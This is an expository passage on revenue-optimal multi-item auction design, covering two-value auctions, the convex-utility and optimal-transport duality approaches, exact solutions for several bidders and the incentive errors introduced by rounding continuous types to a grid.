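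A seller who treats very different items alike can lose almost all of the achievable revenue. Essaidi and Weinberg (2022), in *On Symmetries in Multi-dimensional Mechanism Design*, study additive buyers whose item values are independent but not necessarily identically distributed. They prove that selling only the bundle of all items earns at least a constant fraction of what the best item-symmetric mechanism earns. Suppose item $i$ is worth $100^i$ to a single buyer with probability $100^{-i}$, and otherwise nothing. Selling $m$ such items separately earns 1 per item, or $m$ in total, while the bundle earns at most about 1.01 at any price. It follows from their result that no item-symmetric mechanism earns more than a constant, however many items there are.

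### An explicit auction for two possible values

Theorem A of Liu and colleagues gives a formula that solves the problem for any number of bidders and items when each bidder values each item at either $a$ or $b$, where $a < b$. All values are independent, and each equals $a$ with probability $p$. The resulting auction is DSIC and uses no lotteries, and no DSIC mechanism earns more, even with lotteries.

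If somebody reports a high value for an item, the seller can charge $b$ for it and collect its full value. The difficult items are the *all-low* ones, for which nobody reports a high value. If the seller offers them cheaply, bidders with high values will pretend that their values are low. The auction decides what to do with them by looking at each bidder's *exclusive count*, the number of items that only she reports high. If there are $c$ all-low items, each one has the virtual value

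$$\phi_{c,r} = a - (b-a)\,\frac{\Pr[R > r]}{c\,\Pr[R = r]}$$

for a bidder with exclusive count $r$, where $R$ is the number of high values among $c + r$ independent items. This is Myerson's formula with the count in place of the value. It rises with $r$, so a higher exclusive count means a higher virtual value for all of these items.

The rules are:

1. Rank the bidders by exclusive count, with a fixed order for ties.
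2. Give each item that somebody reports high to the highest-ranked bidder who reports it high.
3. Give all the all-low items to the top-ranked bidder if her virtual value for them is positive. Otherwise keep them.

Take two bidders and two items, with each value equally likely to be 1 or 2. If both items are all-low, then $\phi_{2,0} = 1 - \frac{3/4}{2 \cdot 1/4} = -\tfrac12$, and the seller keeps them. If one item is all-low and nobody has an exclusive item, $\phi_{1,0} = 0$, and she keeps that one too. If one item is all-low and a bidder is alone in reporting the other one high, $\phi_{1,1} = 1 - \frac{1/4}{1/2} = \tfrac12$, and that bidder gets both. Here are some of the outcomes:

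| Bidder 1's values | Bidder 2's values | Allocation | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | The seller keeps both items | None |
| 2, 1 | 1, 1 | Bidder 1 gets both | 3 |
| 2, 2 | 1, 1 | Bidder 1 gets both | 3 |
| 2, 1 | 1, 2 | Each gets the item she values at 2 | 2 each |
| 2, 1 | 2, 1 | Bidder 1 gets item 1; the seller keeps item 2 | 2 |

When her rival reports 1 for both items, a bidder can in effect buy either item for 2 or both for 3, so she pays 3 in both the second and third rows, although her values differ. When the rival reports a high value, she pays 2 for each item she wins. The average revenue over the 16 equally likely profiles is 3.125, compared with 3 from running Myerson's auction for each item.

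A bidder could lower her rival's exclusive count by falsely reporting a high value for an item that the rival also reports high. But she would then pay $b$ for an item worth $a$ to her, and Liu and colleagues show that the lie saves her at most $b-a$, so she does not gain from it.

The proof that the auction is optimal uses a dual certificate in the form of a flow between types. The flow puts positive weight only on lies in which a bidder reports a high value for one item as low. The auction always gives an item to a bidder with the highest virtual value for it, provided that value is positive, so its revenue equals the upper bound from the flow. For a single buyer, the auction reduces to a menu that Chen and colleagues had already proved optimal, with each item at price $b$ and a discount on the full bundle.

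Mertzanidis and Terzoglou solved the corresponding BIC problem in *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms* (2024; conference proceedings 2026). Their method is to guess a flow, give each item to the bidder with the highest non-negative virtual value, and check whether the resulting mechanism is BIC and individually rational. If it is, it must be optimal. In the example above, this gives a revenue of 3.1875 under BIC. The extra 0.0625 comes from the last row of the table, where the seller also sells item 2 because, under BIC, a bidder with one high item has virtual value ½ for her low item whatever her rival reports.

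They also treat two cases without full symmetry, both with two items. If each bidder has her own probability of a high value, one type of flow works for all bidders. If the two items have different probabilities, the solution splits into seven regions, each with its own flow. For a single buyer and many items, exact optimisation is #P-hard when the items differ, so a formula for many differing items is very unlikely.

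Theorem A removes the growth from bidders and items entirely, but it fixes $K$ at 2. Adding a few rare values is enough to make the single-buyer problem #P-hard to solve exactly, though a seller who ignored those values would lose very little.

An error in the values themselves can lose the seller more revenue. Suppose high values in the example are really 1.99 instead of 2. A bidder with one high value will no longer pay 2 for that item or 3 for both, and revenue falls by more than half. If the seller instead designs the auction for values of 0.99 and 1.99, she earns about 3.11, so setting prices slightly too low is much safer than setting them slightly too high.

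### When only neighbouring lies matter

A program also shrinks if some incentive constraints follow from others. The simplest case is a single item with possible values $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_K$. Let $x_k$ be the probability that type $k$ wins and $u_k$ her utility. If type 3 claims to be type 1, she gets

$$u_1 + (t_3 - t_1)x_1 = u_1 + (t_2 - t_1)x_1 + (t_3 - t_2)x_1 \le u_2 + (t_3 - t_2)x_2 \le u_3.$$

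The first inequality holds because type 2 doesn't gain by claiming to be type 1 and because $x_1 \le x_2$, which follows from adding the two constraints between types 1 and 2. The last inequality holds because type 3 doesn't gain by claiming to be type 2. The constraints between neighbours therefore ensure that type 3 doesn't gain by claiming to be type 1. With 100 values, the 198 constraints between neighbours imply all 9,900.

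*Contract-Theoretic Resource Allocation for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2017) designs contracts for infrastructure operators whose types form a single ordered list. It keeps only the incentive constraints between neighbouring types and the participation constraint of the lowest type.

Gabriel Carroll extended the idea to types with several dimensions in 2012. According to *Convex Choice* (2024), he showed that if the type space is *convex* (it contains every point on the line between any two types), ruling out lies to nearby types rules out all lies. For additive bidders, this follows from the argument above. Types on a straight line differ in only one direction, so we can split a long lie into short steps along the line.

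*Convex Choice* calls the result generally inadequate for making multi-item problems tractable, because there are infinitely many directions to check.

A finite grid of types isn't convex, and the saving there is modest. *Bunching and Taxing Multidimensional Skills* (2022) works out which constraints are redundant for a government that taxes workers with several skills. A constraint is redundant if another type lies on the straight line between the two types, and no other constraint can be dropped in advance. On a grid with five values per item, we can count what remains for one bidder:

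| Items | All pairs of true and false types | Pairs with no type between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | 600 | 400 |
| 3 | 15,500 | 12,824 |

With two bidders and three items, this cuts the DSIC constraints from 3.9 million to 3.2 million. As the grid grows, the reduction approaches 39% with two items and 17% with three.

Keeping only the local incentive constraints removes one factor of $K$ from the number of constraints when types form a single line, and little otherwise. It doesn't reduce the number of type profiles, so the problem still grows as before with the number of bidders. Even a problem in which only misreports to neighboring types matter can be hard, as in the #P-hardness proof of Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos for one buyer.

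Small violations of the neighbouring constraints add up. If a solver lets each one fail by $\varepsilon$ and there are $K$ equally spaced values, a bidder at one end of the range can gain up to $(K-1)^2\varepsilon$ by reporting the value at the other end. With 100 values and a tolerance of one millionth, that bound is almost 0.01.

A similar result holds when agents report rankings instead of values. *Local Sufficiency for Partial Strategyproofness* (2020) measures partial truthfulness by a number $r$, where 1 means fully truthful. A mechanism that achieves $r$ against local lies achieves at least $r^2$ against all lies, so 0.9 guarantees at least 0.81.

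### Formulas for trading problems

Outside revenue maximisation, some linear programs have closed-form solutions. Osogami, Kinoshita and Wasserkrug (2024), in *Achieving PAC Guarantees in Mechanism Design through Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a mediator who helps $N$ players trade. The mediator wants every decision to maximise the players' total value, truth-telling to be a dominant strategy, no player of any type to lose on average by taking part, and the mediator's own budget to balance on average.

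The mediator can get the first two properties by paying each player the total value that the decision brings to everyone else, and charging her a fee that doesn't depend on her own report. The player's utility is then the total surplus $w$ minus the fee, so she, like the mediator, wants the decision that maximizes $w$. This leaves only the fees to find. In general a player's fee may depend on everyone else's type, which gives a linear program with $N K^{N-1}$ unknowns, or ten billion for ten players with ten types each. *Mechanism Learning for Trading Networks* (2022), an earlier paper on the same kind of problem, reported that its program became intractable as the number of trades, players or types grew.

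Osogami and colleagues prove that constant fees are enough whenever

$$\sum_{n} \min_{t_n} \mathbb{E}[w \mid t_n] \;\ge\; (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[w].$$

Each player's fee is then the average surplus when she has her least favourable type, minus a share of what is left over. Ten players therefore require ten numbers. If the players' types are independent and the condition fails, no choice of fees works.

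The condition fails in Myerson's example, where a seller values an object at 0 or 80 and a buyer values it at 20 or 100. The surplus from trading is 100, 20, 20 or 0, with an average of 35. A seller with value 80 expects a surplus of 10, as does a buyer with value 20. The left side is therefore 20 and the right side is 35, so a mediator who wants every beneficial trade to happen has to contribute 15 on average. If she charges each trader a fee of 10, she pays a net total of 80 when the surplus is 100. When no trade is worthwhile, each trader pays her 10 and gets nothing, which is allowed because traders are only guaranteed not to lose on average.

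Calculating the averages in the formula exactly still requires finding the best decision at all $K^N$ type profiles, which is feasible for around ten players. For more, Osogami and colleagues estimate each minimum by sampling, a problem similar to estimating the average payout of the best of several slot machines. The number of decisions to compute then grows like $KN \log N$. They ran the method with up to 128 players, while earlier numerical work had handled two.

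These mechanisms cope fairly well with errors in the assumed distribution. Such errors don't affect truth-telling or efficient decisions, but they do affect the budget, and the effect grows with the number of players. With ten players, an error of 1 in the estimated average surplus puts the budget off by 9. If types are correlated, the constant fees are still optimal whenever the condition holds, but when it fails, more complicated fees may succeed.

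### Searching within a family

A designer can also choose a family of mechanisms with a few adjustable numbers and search for the best member. For a single buyer, one such family sets a price for each of the $m$ items and a price for the bundle of all of them, which makes $m + 1$ numbers. Another family is the affine maximisers, which choose the outcome with the highest weighted sum of values plus a bonus specific to that outcome.

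When the search is restricted to a parameterized family of mechanisms, the number of unknowns no longer depends on the number of agents, items or values. But the search is no longer a linear program, and even calculating the revenue of one mechanism in the family can be hard. Finding the best bundle price, a single number, is #P-hard. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025), in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, point out that the approach is only partly automatic, because a person has to think of a good family, and that it has worked only in some domains.

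Sometimes a theorem identifies the family of mechanisms to consider. In *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, Nath and Sandholm (2016) study groups, such as friends choosing a film, who want payments among themselves to sum to zero. They prove that any DSIC mechanism for this setting that uses no lotteries and treats the options alike must have a "sink", a person whose preferences it ignores and who receives the others' payments. The worst-case welfare loss per person shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the group size $n$ grows.

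No such description is known for mechanisms with lotteries, so Nath and Sandholm went back to computing the optimum for two agents. Lotteries cut the loss by a factor of 7 with three possible levels of value, but by a factor of less than 5 with more levels, so the small type space had made lotteries look better than they are.

Liu, Guo and Conitzer use a language model to write mechanisms as short programs for selling one item to bidders with correlated values. The model writes the rule that picks the winner, and a search procedure repeatedly asks it for improved versions. Fixed code then enforces truthfulness. If a bidder could win with some bid and lose with a higher one, the code raises her price until every bid above it wins. This can reduce revenue, since nobody may be willing to pay the higher price, so the search includes that loss when it scores each program by simulation. The method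 rediscovered Myerson's auction in special cases. People can read and check the resulting rules, but the method doesn't prove them optimal, as solving a linear program would.

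## Why continuous types resist exact solution

The methods so far start from a finite list of types, which does not exist when an item's value can be any number in an interval. The program then has unknowns for every point of the type space and an incentive constraint for every pair of points. With a single buyer, though, the seller can replace all these unknowns and constraints with one convex function.

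### A mechanism as a convex function

Take an additive buyer whose values for $m$ items are $v = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$, with probability density $f(v)$. A mechanism gives her item $j$ with probability $x_j(v)$ and charges her $p(v)$. If she tells the truth, her utility is $u(v) = \sum_j v_j x_j(v) - p(v)$. If she reports $w$ instead, she gets $\sum_j v_j x_j(w) - p(w)$, which equals $u(w) + \sum_j (v_j - w_j)\,x_j(w)$. The mechanism is therefore truthful exactly when, for all $v$ and $w$,

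$$u(v) \;\ge\; u(w) + \sum_j (v_j - w_j)\,x_j(w).$$

For a fixed report $w$, the right side is a linear function of $v$ that equals $u$ at $v = w$ and never exceeds it. Because $u$ has such a supporting plane at every point, it is convex, and its slope at $w$ in the direction of item $j$ is the probability $x_j(w)$.

The argument also works in reverse. Start from any convex function $u \ge 0$ whose slopes all lie between 0 and 1. Give the buyer each item with a probability equal to the slope in that direction, and charge her $p(v) = \sum_j v_j\,\partial u/\partial v_j - u(v)$. A convex function never falls below its tangent planes, so the inequality holds and the mechanism is truthful. It is individually rational because $u$ is never negative. Jean-Charles Rochet established this equivalence in the 1980s. The seller's problem is now to maximise

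$$\int \Bigl(\sum_j v_j\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v_j}(v) - u(v)\Bigr) f(v)\,dv$$

over convex functions $u \ge 0$ with slopes between 0 and 1.

For one item with a price of 1/2, $u$ is zero up to 1/2 and then rises with slope 1. A lottery would add a segment with slope between 0 and 1. In general, each menu entry corresponds to a plane, and $u$ equals the highest plane at each point.

### Two items with uniform values

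Suppose the buyer's values for two items are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. Integration by parts removes the slopes from the revenue formula, because $\int_0^1 v_1\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v_1}\,dv_1 = u(1, v_2) - \int_0^1 u\,dv_1$, and the same holds for item 2. The revenue becomes

$$\int_0^1 u(1,t)\,dt + \int_0^1 u(t,1)\,dt - 3\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 u(v_1,v_2)\,dv_1\,dv_2.$$

So each type's utility enters the seller's revenue with weight $+1$ along the two edges of the square where one value is 1, and $-3$ in the interior. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2014), in *Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist*, derived such weights for any smooth density on a box of types. They also put a weight of $+1$ on the lowest type, here $(0,0)$, which makes the weights sum to zero and leaves revenue unchanged as long as that type's utility is zero.

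Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent found the optimal menu in 2006. The buyer can have either item for $2/3$, or both for $(4-\sqrt2)/3 \approx 0.862$. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that in an optimal mechanism with a finite menu, the weights of all the types who make the same choice sum to zero. We can recover both prices from this rule.

The types who buy only item 1 fill a strip beside the edge where $v_1 = 1$. Along each horizontal line, the edge contributes $+1$ and the interior contributes $-3$ per unit of length. The two contributions must cancel, so the strip is $1/3$ wide and the price of one item is $2/3$.

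The types who buy nothing include $(0,0)$, which has weight $+1$, so their region must have area $1/3$. The region is a square of side $2/3$ and area $4/9$, minus a triangular corner that the bundle price cuts off. The corner must have area $1/9$, so its two equal sides are $\sqrt2/3$ long. The bundle price is then $4/3 - \sqrt2/3$.

This menu earns $(12 + 2\sqrt2)/27 \approx 0.549$. Selling only the bundle at its best price earns 0.544, and selling each item separately at 1/2 earns 0.5.

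### A shipping plan as a certificate

Balanced weights yield a candidate mechanism but don't prove that it is optimal. To prove that, Daskalakis and colleagues use a dual transport problem, in which positive weights are goods and negative weights are demand for them. Shipping one unit from type $s$ to type $t$ costs $\|s-t\|_1$, the sum of the absolute differences between their values for each item. Before shipping, we can at no cost move goods to types with higher values and spread goods out without changing their average position.

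The cost of any complete plan is an upper bound on the revenue of every truthful mechanism. Write $\mu$ for the original weights, $\mu'$ for the weights after the free operations and $\gamma(s,t)$ for the amount shipped from $s$ to $t$. Then

$$\int u\,d\mu \;\le\; \int u\,d\mu' \;=\; \int \bigl(u(s) - u(t)\bigr)\,d\gamma(s,t) \;\le\; \int \|s-t\|_1\,d\gamma(s,t).$$

The left side is the revenue. The first inequality holds because $u$ is increasing and convex, so neither free operation can lower the total. The last holds because the slopes of $u$ are at most 1.

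For the two uniform items, the unit of goods at $(0,0)$ moves up at no cost to cover the types who buy nothing. In each single-item strip, the goods on the edge move inwards by $1/6$ on average, which costs 0.065 for the two strips together. In the region where types buy the bundle, goods from both edges move left and down at a cost of 0.484. The total of 0.549 equals the menu's revenue, so no mechanism earns more.

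With one item, the same picture reproduces Myerson's theory. For a value uniform on $[0,1]$, the weights are $+1$ at the top, $-2$ per unit in the interior and $+1$ at the bottom. The amount that must pass down through type $v$ is $1 - 2(1-v) = 2v - 1$, the virtual value of that type. When virtual values are not increasing, the plan needs the free spreading operation, which corresponds to ironing.

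Daskalakis and colleagues proved that a plan with exactly the optimal cost always exists if types lie in a bounded box and the density is smooth. They also found a test that a mechanism with a finite menu passes if and only if it is optimal. The test applies separately to each group of types that choose the same menu entry. Within each group, it must be possible to turn the positive weights into the negative ones by spreading them out, raising values for items the group never gets, and lowering values for items the group always gets.

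The test shows that for $m$ items with independent values uniform on $[c, c+1]$, selling only the full bundle is optimal once $c$ is large enough. For two items, Gregory Pavlov had already shown that a $c$ of about 0.077 is enough. But for any fixed $c$, selling only the bundle stops being optimal once there are enough items, even though it then captures almost all of the buyer's value.

Suppose $c = 1$ and there are four items. The types who refuse the bundle must have a total weight of zero, and the lowest type contributes $+1$. If the price is at most 5, the other types who refuse fill only a small corner of the cube. Their negative weights total at most 0.875 in magnitude, too little to cancel the $+1$. At a higher price, the types who refuse include some who value an item at 2, the maximum. Those types have positive weight, and the seller would gain by leaving them some utility. So no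 bundle price passes the test.

### Why other distributions are harder

Having infinitely many types doesn't by itself rule out an exact solution, since Myerson's auction handles a continuum of values for a single item with a short formula. But the usual tools for infinite problems fail when there are several items. Because revenue is linear in $u$, its derivative doesn't vanish at a unique best point, and the optimum depends on which constraints bind. Daskalakis and colleagues contrast this with a seller whose production costs are strictly convex, for whom first-order conditions characterise the optimum.

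**Convexity ties distant types together.** The proof for two uniform items never required spreading goods out, so its bound would hold even for functions that are not convex. This is not true in general. If instead the value of item 1 is uniform on $[4,16]$ and that of item 2 on $[4,7]$, the optimal menu earns about 9.78. It offers both items for 12, or item 2 for certain and item 1 with probability 1/2 for 8.

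The buyers who choose the lottery have values for item 1 between 4 and 8. Judging by the weights, the seller would like to leave more utility to those between 4 and about 6.7, and less to those at exactly 4 or above 6.7. But the resulting bump would make $u$ non-convex, and ignoring convexity would give a revenue that no truthful mechanism can reach.

**The regions have unknown boundaries.** The seller has to determine which types receive the same outcome while also determining the outcomes. With two uniform items, the boundaries are straight lines that depend on two prices. They can be far more complicated, as in the related problem of a monopolist who sells goods with two adjustable qualities and whose production cost is half the sum of the squared qualities.

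Jean-Charles Rochet and Philippe Choné proposed an explicit solution to this problem for types uniform on a square, but it turned out to be wrong. Kolesnikov (2024), in *Auctions and mass transportation*, describes the solution that Robert McCann and Kelvin Shuangjian Zhang worked out later, partly by proof and partly from numerical simulations. It has four kinds of region:

- Types near the lowest corner buy nothing.
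- In the next band, everybody with the same total value gets the same product, and there is a formula for $u$.
- In two side regions, the types along certain line segments share a product. The angles of the segments satisfy differential equations that have no explicit solution.
- Every remaining type gets a product of her own, and $u$ solves a standard partial differential equation.

The border of the last region is a *free boundary*, so finding it is part of the problem. Mathematicians are still studying its shape, for example in *On the Hausdorff dimension and singularities of the monopolist's free boundary curve* (2026). In some cases the seller can avoid such boundaries. *Multi-to-one dimensional and semi-discrete screening* (2025) studies buyers with two-dimensional types and goods that differ in only one dimension. It identifies conditions under which simple numerical methods, or even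 a formula, give the solution.

**The optimal menu can be infinite.** Daskalakis and colleagues solved the case of two independent items, each with density $2(1-t)$ on $[0,1]$, which makes low values more likely than high ones. The optimal menu offers both items for about 0.5535. It also contains a lottery for every $t$ between 0 and about 0.062, which gives one item for certain and the other with probability $2/(4-5t)^2$. This probability ranges from 12.5% to 14.7%, and the lottery prices all lie between 0.500 and 0.501.

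The continuum of menu entries arises because the weights now vary across the type space. For types who value item 1 at a small $t$, the weights cancel only if the boundary between buying and not buying lies where item 2 is worth $(2-3t)/(4-5t)$. This boundary is a curve, and its steepness at each point determines the probability of getting item 1, so that probability changes with $t$. For uniform values, the boundary is straight and one menu entry is enough for the whole strip.

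Every optimal mechanism for this distribution produces the same function $u$, so no finite menu is optimal. The infinite menu still has a short formula, and the lotteries add little revenue. Selling only the bundle, at a price of about 0.548, earns 0.3309 instead of 0.3311. *Bounding the Menu-Size of Approximately Optimal Auctions via Optimal-Transport Duality* (2017) uses the shipping plan for this example to derive a minimum revenue loss for menus of a given finite size.

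**Existence and duality need proofs.** A finite linear program with a bounded objective always has an optimal solution and a matching dual certificate. With continuous types, neither is guaranteed. *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods* (2026) points out that an optimal mechanism may not exist even for a single good. Suppose the buyer's value is at least $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$, for every $t \ge 0$. A price of $t$ earns $t/(t+1)$, which approaches 1 as $t$ grows but never reaches it.

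For several goods, Daskalakis and colleagues proved that an optimal mechanism exists as part of their duality theorem. The 2026 paper gives an elementary proof. It takes a sequence of mechanisms whose revenues approach the best possible value and considers the limit of their utility functions. This limit is convex because the utility functions are convex, so it defines a truthful mechanism.

The usual theorems on infinite linear programs do not readily give strong duality, which says that the best upper bound equals the best revenue. Daskalakis and colleagues expected those theorems to fail here and built their own proof with tools from optimal transport. They knew of no extension to unbounded types, but every plan still gives an upper bound on revenue if high values are rare enough. This weaker result is enough to solve particular cases, such as two items with independent exponential values.

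Mistakes are easy to make in this area. Kolesnikov's survey corrects a claim, made in a 2023 article he co-wrote, that the dual of the monopolist's problem always has a certain kind of well-behaved optimal solution.

### Several bidders

The shipping problem depends on removing the slopes of $u$ by integration by parts. With one buyer this works because the supply constraint limits each slope, which is a probability, separately to at most 1. With several bidders, how often one type can win depends on how often the other types win, so the constraint applies to all the slopes together.

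Kolesnikov and colleagues study $n$ bidders with independent, identically distributed types under BIC. They describe each bidder's reduced form by a convex function $u$, whose slopes are now her average winning probabilities $\pi_j(v)$. Instead of Border's inequalities, they use a condition that Sergiu Hart and Philip Reny proved for one item in 2015. For every item $j$ and every increasing convex function $\varphi$,

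$$\int \varphi(\pi_j(v))\,f(v)\,dv \;\le\; \int_0^1 \varphi(z^{n-1})\,dz.$$

Here $z^{n-1}$ is the probability that a bidder who ranks above a fraction $z$ of the population beats all $n-1$ rivals. The condition limits how much winning probability the seller can concentrate on a few types. For example, it rules out the case that failed Border's test, in which each of two bidders is certain to win half the time. With $\varphi(t) = \max(t - \tfrac12, 0)$, the left side is $1/4$ and the right side is $1/8$.

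These slopes cannot be integrated away, so Kolesnikov and colleagues use another transport problem, which Martin Beckmann introduced in 1952. A plan in this problem specifies the whole route that goods take, as a flow with a direction and an intensity at every point. The dual has two ingredients. For each item there is an increasing convex function $\varphi_j$ with $\varphi_j(0) = 0$, which puts a price on high winning probabilities. There is also a flow $c(v)$ with one component per item, which must satisfy

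$$\int \Bigl(\sum_j v_j\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v_j} - u\Bigr) f\,dv \;\le\; \int \sum_j \frac{\partial u}{\partial v_j}\,c_j\,f\,dv$$

for every increasing convex $u$ with $u(0) = 0$. With $\varphi_j^*(y) = \max_t\,(ty - \varphi_j(t))$, the revenue from all $n$ bidders is at most

$$n \sum_j \Bigl(\int \varphi_j^*(c_j(v))\,f(v)\,dv + \int_0^1 \varphi_j(z^{n-1})\,dz\Bigr).$$

The left side of the flow condition is the revenue from one bidder. On the right side, each product $\pi_j c_j$ is at most $\varphi_j^*(c_j) + \varphi_j(\pi_j)$, by the definition of $\varphi_j^*$, and Hart and Reny's condition bounds the average of $\varphi_j(\pi_j)$. Kolesnikov and colleagues proved that the lowest revenue bound obtained this way equals the optimal revenue, and that an optimal auction exists.

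For one item, the optimal flow is Myerson's ironed virtual value. With two bidders and values uniform on $[0,1]$, take $c(v) = \max(0, 2v-1)$, and let $\varphi(t) = (t-\tfrac12)^2$ for $t > \tfrac12$ and $\varphi(t) = 0$ otherwise. The bound is then $2\,(1/6 + 1/24) = 5/12$, which equals the expected revenue of Myerson's auction.

For several items, the flow generalises virtual values by assigning each type one number per item. Kolesnikov showed that if an optimal flow has a density, each item goes to the bidder with the highest flow value for it, as long as that value is positive and no other bidder ties it. With one bidder, the dual's objective simplifies, and the dual has the same value as the shipping problem of Daskalakis and colleagues.

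The dual also gives a short proof of a theorem by Philippe Jehiel and others that selling each item in a separate auction is never optimal for two or more bidders with independent, continuously distributed values. If separate auctions were optimal, each component of the flow would be the ironed virtual value of one item. Each virtual value subtracts the bidder's utility once, so with two items the flow subtracts it twice, while the revenue formula subtracts it only once. The flow condition therefore fails for a function $u$ that is positive only for bidders with high values for both items.

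An optimal flow need not have a density. Kolesnikov and colleagues solved the dual for one bidder and two uniform items, and found that some of the flow can run along the edge of the square, a line with no area. They had to allow such *singular* flows to guarantee that the dual has an optimal solution. Kolesnikov notes that this example also has optimal flows without a singular part. Nobody knows whether a non-singular optimal flow always exists.

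A certificate also helps little without a candidate mechanism to certify. For two bidders and two items with values uniform on $[0,1]$, Kolesnikov and colleagues computed the optimal BIC auction numerically and found no sign of a formula, since even the parts of the solution that look linear or quadratic are not.

### Exact solutions from 2025 and 2026

In some cases with two bidders and two items, the optimal DSIC mechanism has a formula. Okada and Mikami showed that when all four values are uniform on $[c, c+1]$ and $c$ is large enough, an affine maximiser without lotteries earns the most of all DSIC mechanisms. If the seller has to sell both items, a similar result holds for every $c \ge 0$. Their work gives the first closed-form optimum for several additive bidders and several items with independent, identically distributed continuous values. Neither result covers values uniform on $[0,1]$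 when the seller may keep an item.

Hashimoto, Kuwahara and Nonaka (2025), in *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design*, solved two families of problems with any number of items and a single buyer who wants only one. They used a neural network to guess the optimal mechanism in small cases, generalised the guess and proved it optimal using duality.

In the first family, the value of item $j$ is below $t$ with probability $t^{\alpha_j}$, for $t$ between 0 and 1. The seller should charge the same price for every item, even though the distributions differ. The price is $(A+1)^{-1/A}$, where $A$ is the sum of the exponents $\alpha_j$. For two uniform items, $A = 2$ and the price is about 0.577.

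In the second family, all values are independent and uniform on $[c, c+1]$. A single price for any item is optimal if and only if $c$ is at most a threshold that depends on the number of items. The threshold is exactly 1 for two items and about 1.31 for three. For an additive buyer, by contrast, a single price for the bundle is optimal when $c$ is large.

Mertzanidis and Terzoglou give a weaker result for an additive buyer, but it covers far more distributions. If the values are independent and continuous, selling only the full bundle comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the optimal revenue once the values are large enough.

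### What "exact" can mean

An exact solution in the strongest sense is a formula, such as the optimal prices $2/3$ and $(4-\sqrt2)/3$ for two uniform items. The optimal revenue in this case, $(12+2\sqrt2)/27$, is irrational, but a finite linear program with rational data always has a rational optimal value. So no linear program on a grid with rational values and probabilities can give the exact revenue, however fine the grid.

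Many formulas also contain numbers that have to be computed. The bundle price of 0.5535 in the example with infinitely many lotteries solves an equation. For items uniform on $[0,1]$, Yiannis Giannakopoulos and Elias Koutsoupias proposed a mechanism whose prices depend on the roots of certain polynomials. They proved that it is optimal for up to six items and conjectured that it is optimal for any number of items.

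A solution can also be exact in the sense that it comes with a certificate. A shipping plan that costs as much as a mechanism earns proves that the mechanism is optimal, however the mechanism was found. Certificates remain useful when the cost and revenue differ slightly. If a mechanism earns 0.549 and a valid plan costs 0.550, the optimal revenue lies between the two, so the mechanism loses at most 0.001. To be valid, the plan must satisfy the constraints of the continuous problem, not only those at the points of a grid.

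In the weakest sense, solving the problem means having a procedure that gets arbitrarily close to the optimum, usually by solving it on finer and finer grids and bounding the error from each grid. Sometimes the limit itself is exact. Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2026), in *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions*, studied one additive buyer whose values for two items are independent and identically distributed. They compared the optimal revenue with the revenue from selling the items separately. For values on the grid $0, 1/K, 2/K, \dots, 1$, they constructed tight dual certificates for every $K$. As $K$ grows, the worst possible ratio between the two revenues tends to $1 + W \approx 1.2785$, where $W$ solves $We^W = 1/e$. They proved that this constant is the exact worst-case ratio over all continuous distributions of this kind, without finding the optimal mechanism for each one.

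## The error made by putting continuous types on a grid

For two identically distributed items, a calculation on ever finer grids had an exact limit, but a designer usually has to stop at some finite grid. The standard method is to choose grid points, give each one the probability of the values that round to it, and solve the finite program. Bidders' values can lie between grid points, so the designer rounds their reports to the grid before applying the solution. *Simple and Nearly Optimal Multi-Item Auctions* (2012) does this for several bidders and notes that the resulting auctions are only approximately truthful.

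### How rounding creates gains from lying

A seller has one item and two bidders with values between 0 and 1, and she uses a grid with a spacing of 0.1. The higher report wins, a coin toss breaks ties, and the winner pays her rival's report. This auction is DSIC for bidders whose values are exactly 0.1, 0.2 and so on. But if a bidder's value is 0.58 and her rival reports 0.5, the seller rounds the bidder's truthful report down to 0.5. The bidder then gains 0.08 half the time, or 0.04 on average. If she claims 0.6 instead, she wins for certain, still pays 0.5 and gains 0.08.

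Rounding up can make a bidder regret taking part. If two bidders have value 0.51, both values are rounded to 0.6, and whoever wins the tie pays 0.6 for an item worth 0.51 to her. Rounding to the nearest point does the same to bidders just below a grid point. Rounding down never causes this loss, because a bidder gets the same items at the same price as the grid type below her and values them at least as highly.

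With one item, the seller can also remove the gain from lying. If she charges 0.55 instead of 0.5 to a bidder who outbids a rival at 0.5, the bidder with value 0.58 gets only 0.03 by claiming 0.6, less than the 0.04 from bidding honestly. Gonczarowski and Weinberg (2018), in *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization*, proved that Myerson's auction for the grid stays exactly DSIC when the seller rounds values down, because its payments already have this form.

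With several items, changing the payments is rarely enough to make truthful reporting optimal. Suppose a seller offers a single buyer two items together for 1. A buyer with values 0.58 and 0.49 would pay that, but rounding down to multiples of 0.1 turns her values into 0.5 and 0.4, so she gets nothing. If she claims 0.6 for the first item, she gets both and gains 0.07.

In a truthful mechanism, the buyer's utility is a convex function of her values, and its slopes are her probabilities of getting each item. Rounding makes these probabilities constant within each cell of the grid. Because her utility cannot jump at the border between two cells, her probability of getting item 2 must stay the same if only her value for item 1 changes as she crosses the border. So a rounded mechanism is exactly truthful only if each item's probability depends on that item's value alone, as when the seller prices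 the items separately.

The gains are at least small. Let $v$ be an additive bidder's true type, $w$ the grid type below it, and $w'$ another grid type that she might claim to be. Type $w$ gains nothing by claiming $w'$, so the true type gains at most

$$\sum_j (v_j - w_j)\,\bigl(x_j(w') - x_j(w)\bigr),$$

which is less than $m\varepsilon$ for $m$ items and a spacing of $\varepsilon$. With five points per item, as in the 69-hour solver run, the spacing for values between 0 and 1 is 0.2, so the bound for three items is 0.6. Gonczarowski and Weinberg prove a similar bound, $2m\varepsilon$, for a much wider class of bidders.

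Gains of this size may still matter to a designer. Conitzer, Feng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* that bidders who take part repeatedly may find a lie that reliably benefits them. Once bidders lie, the designer can no longer rely on the revenue she calculated for honest reports.

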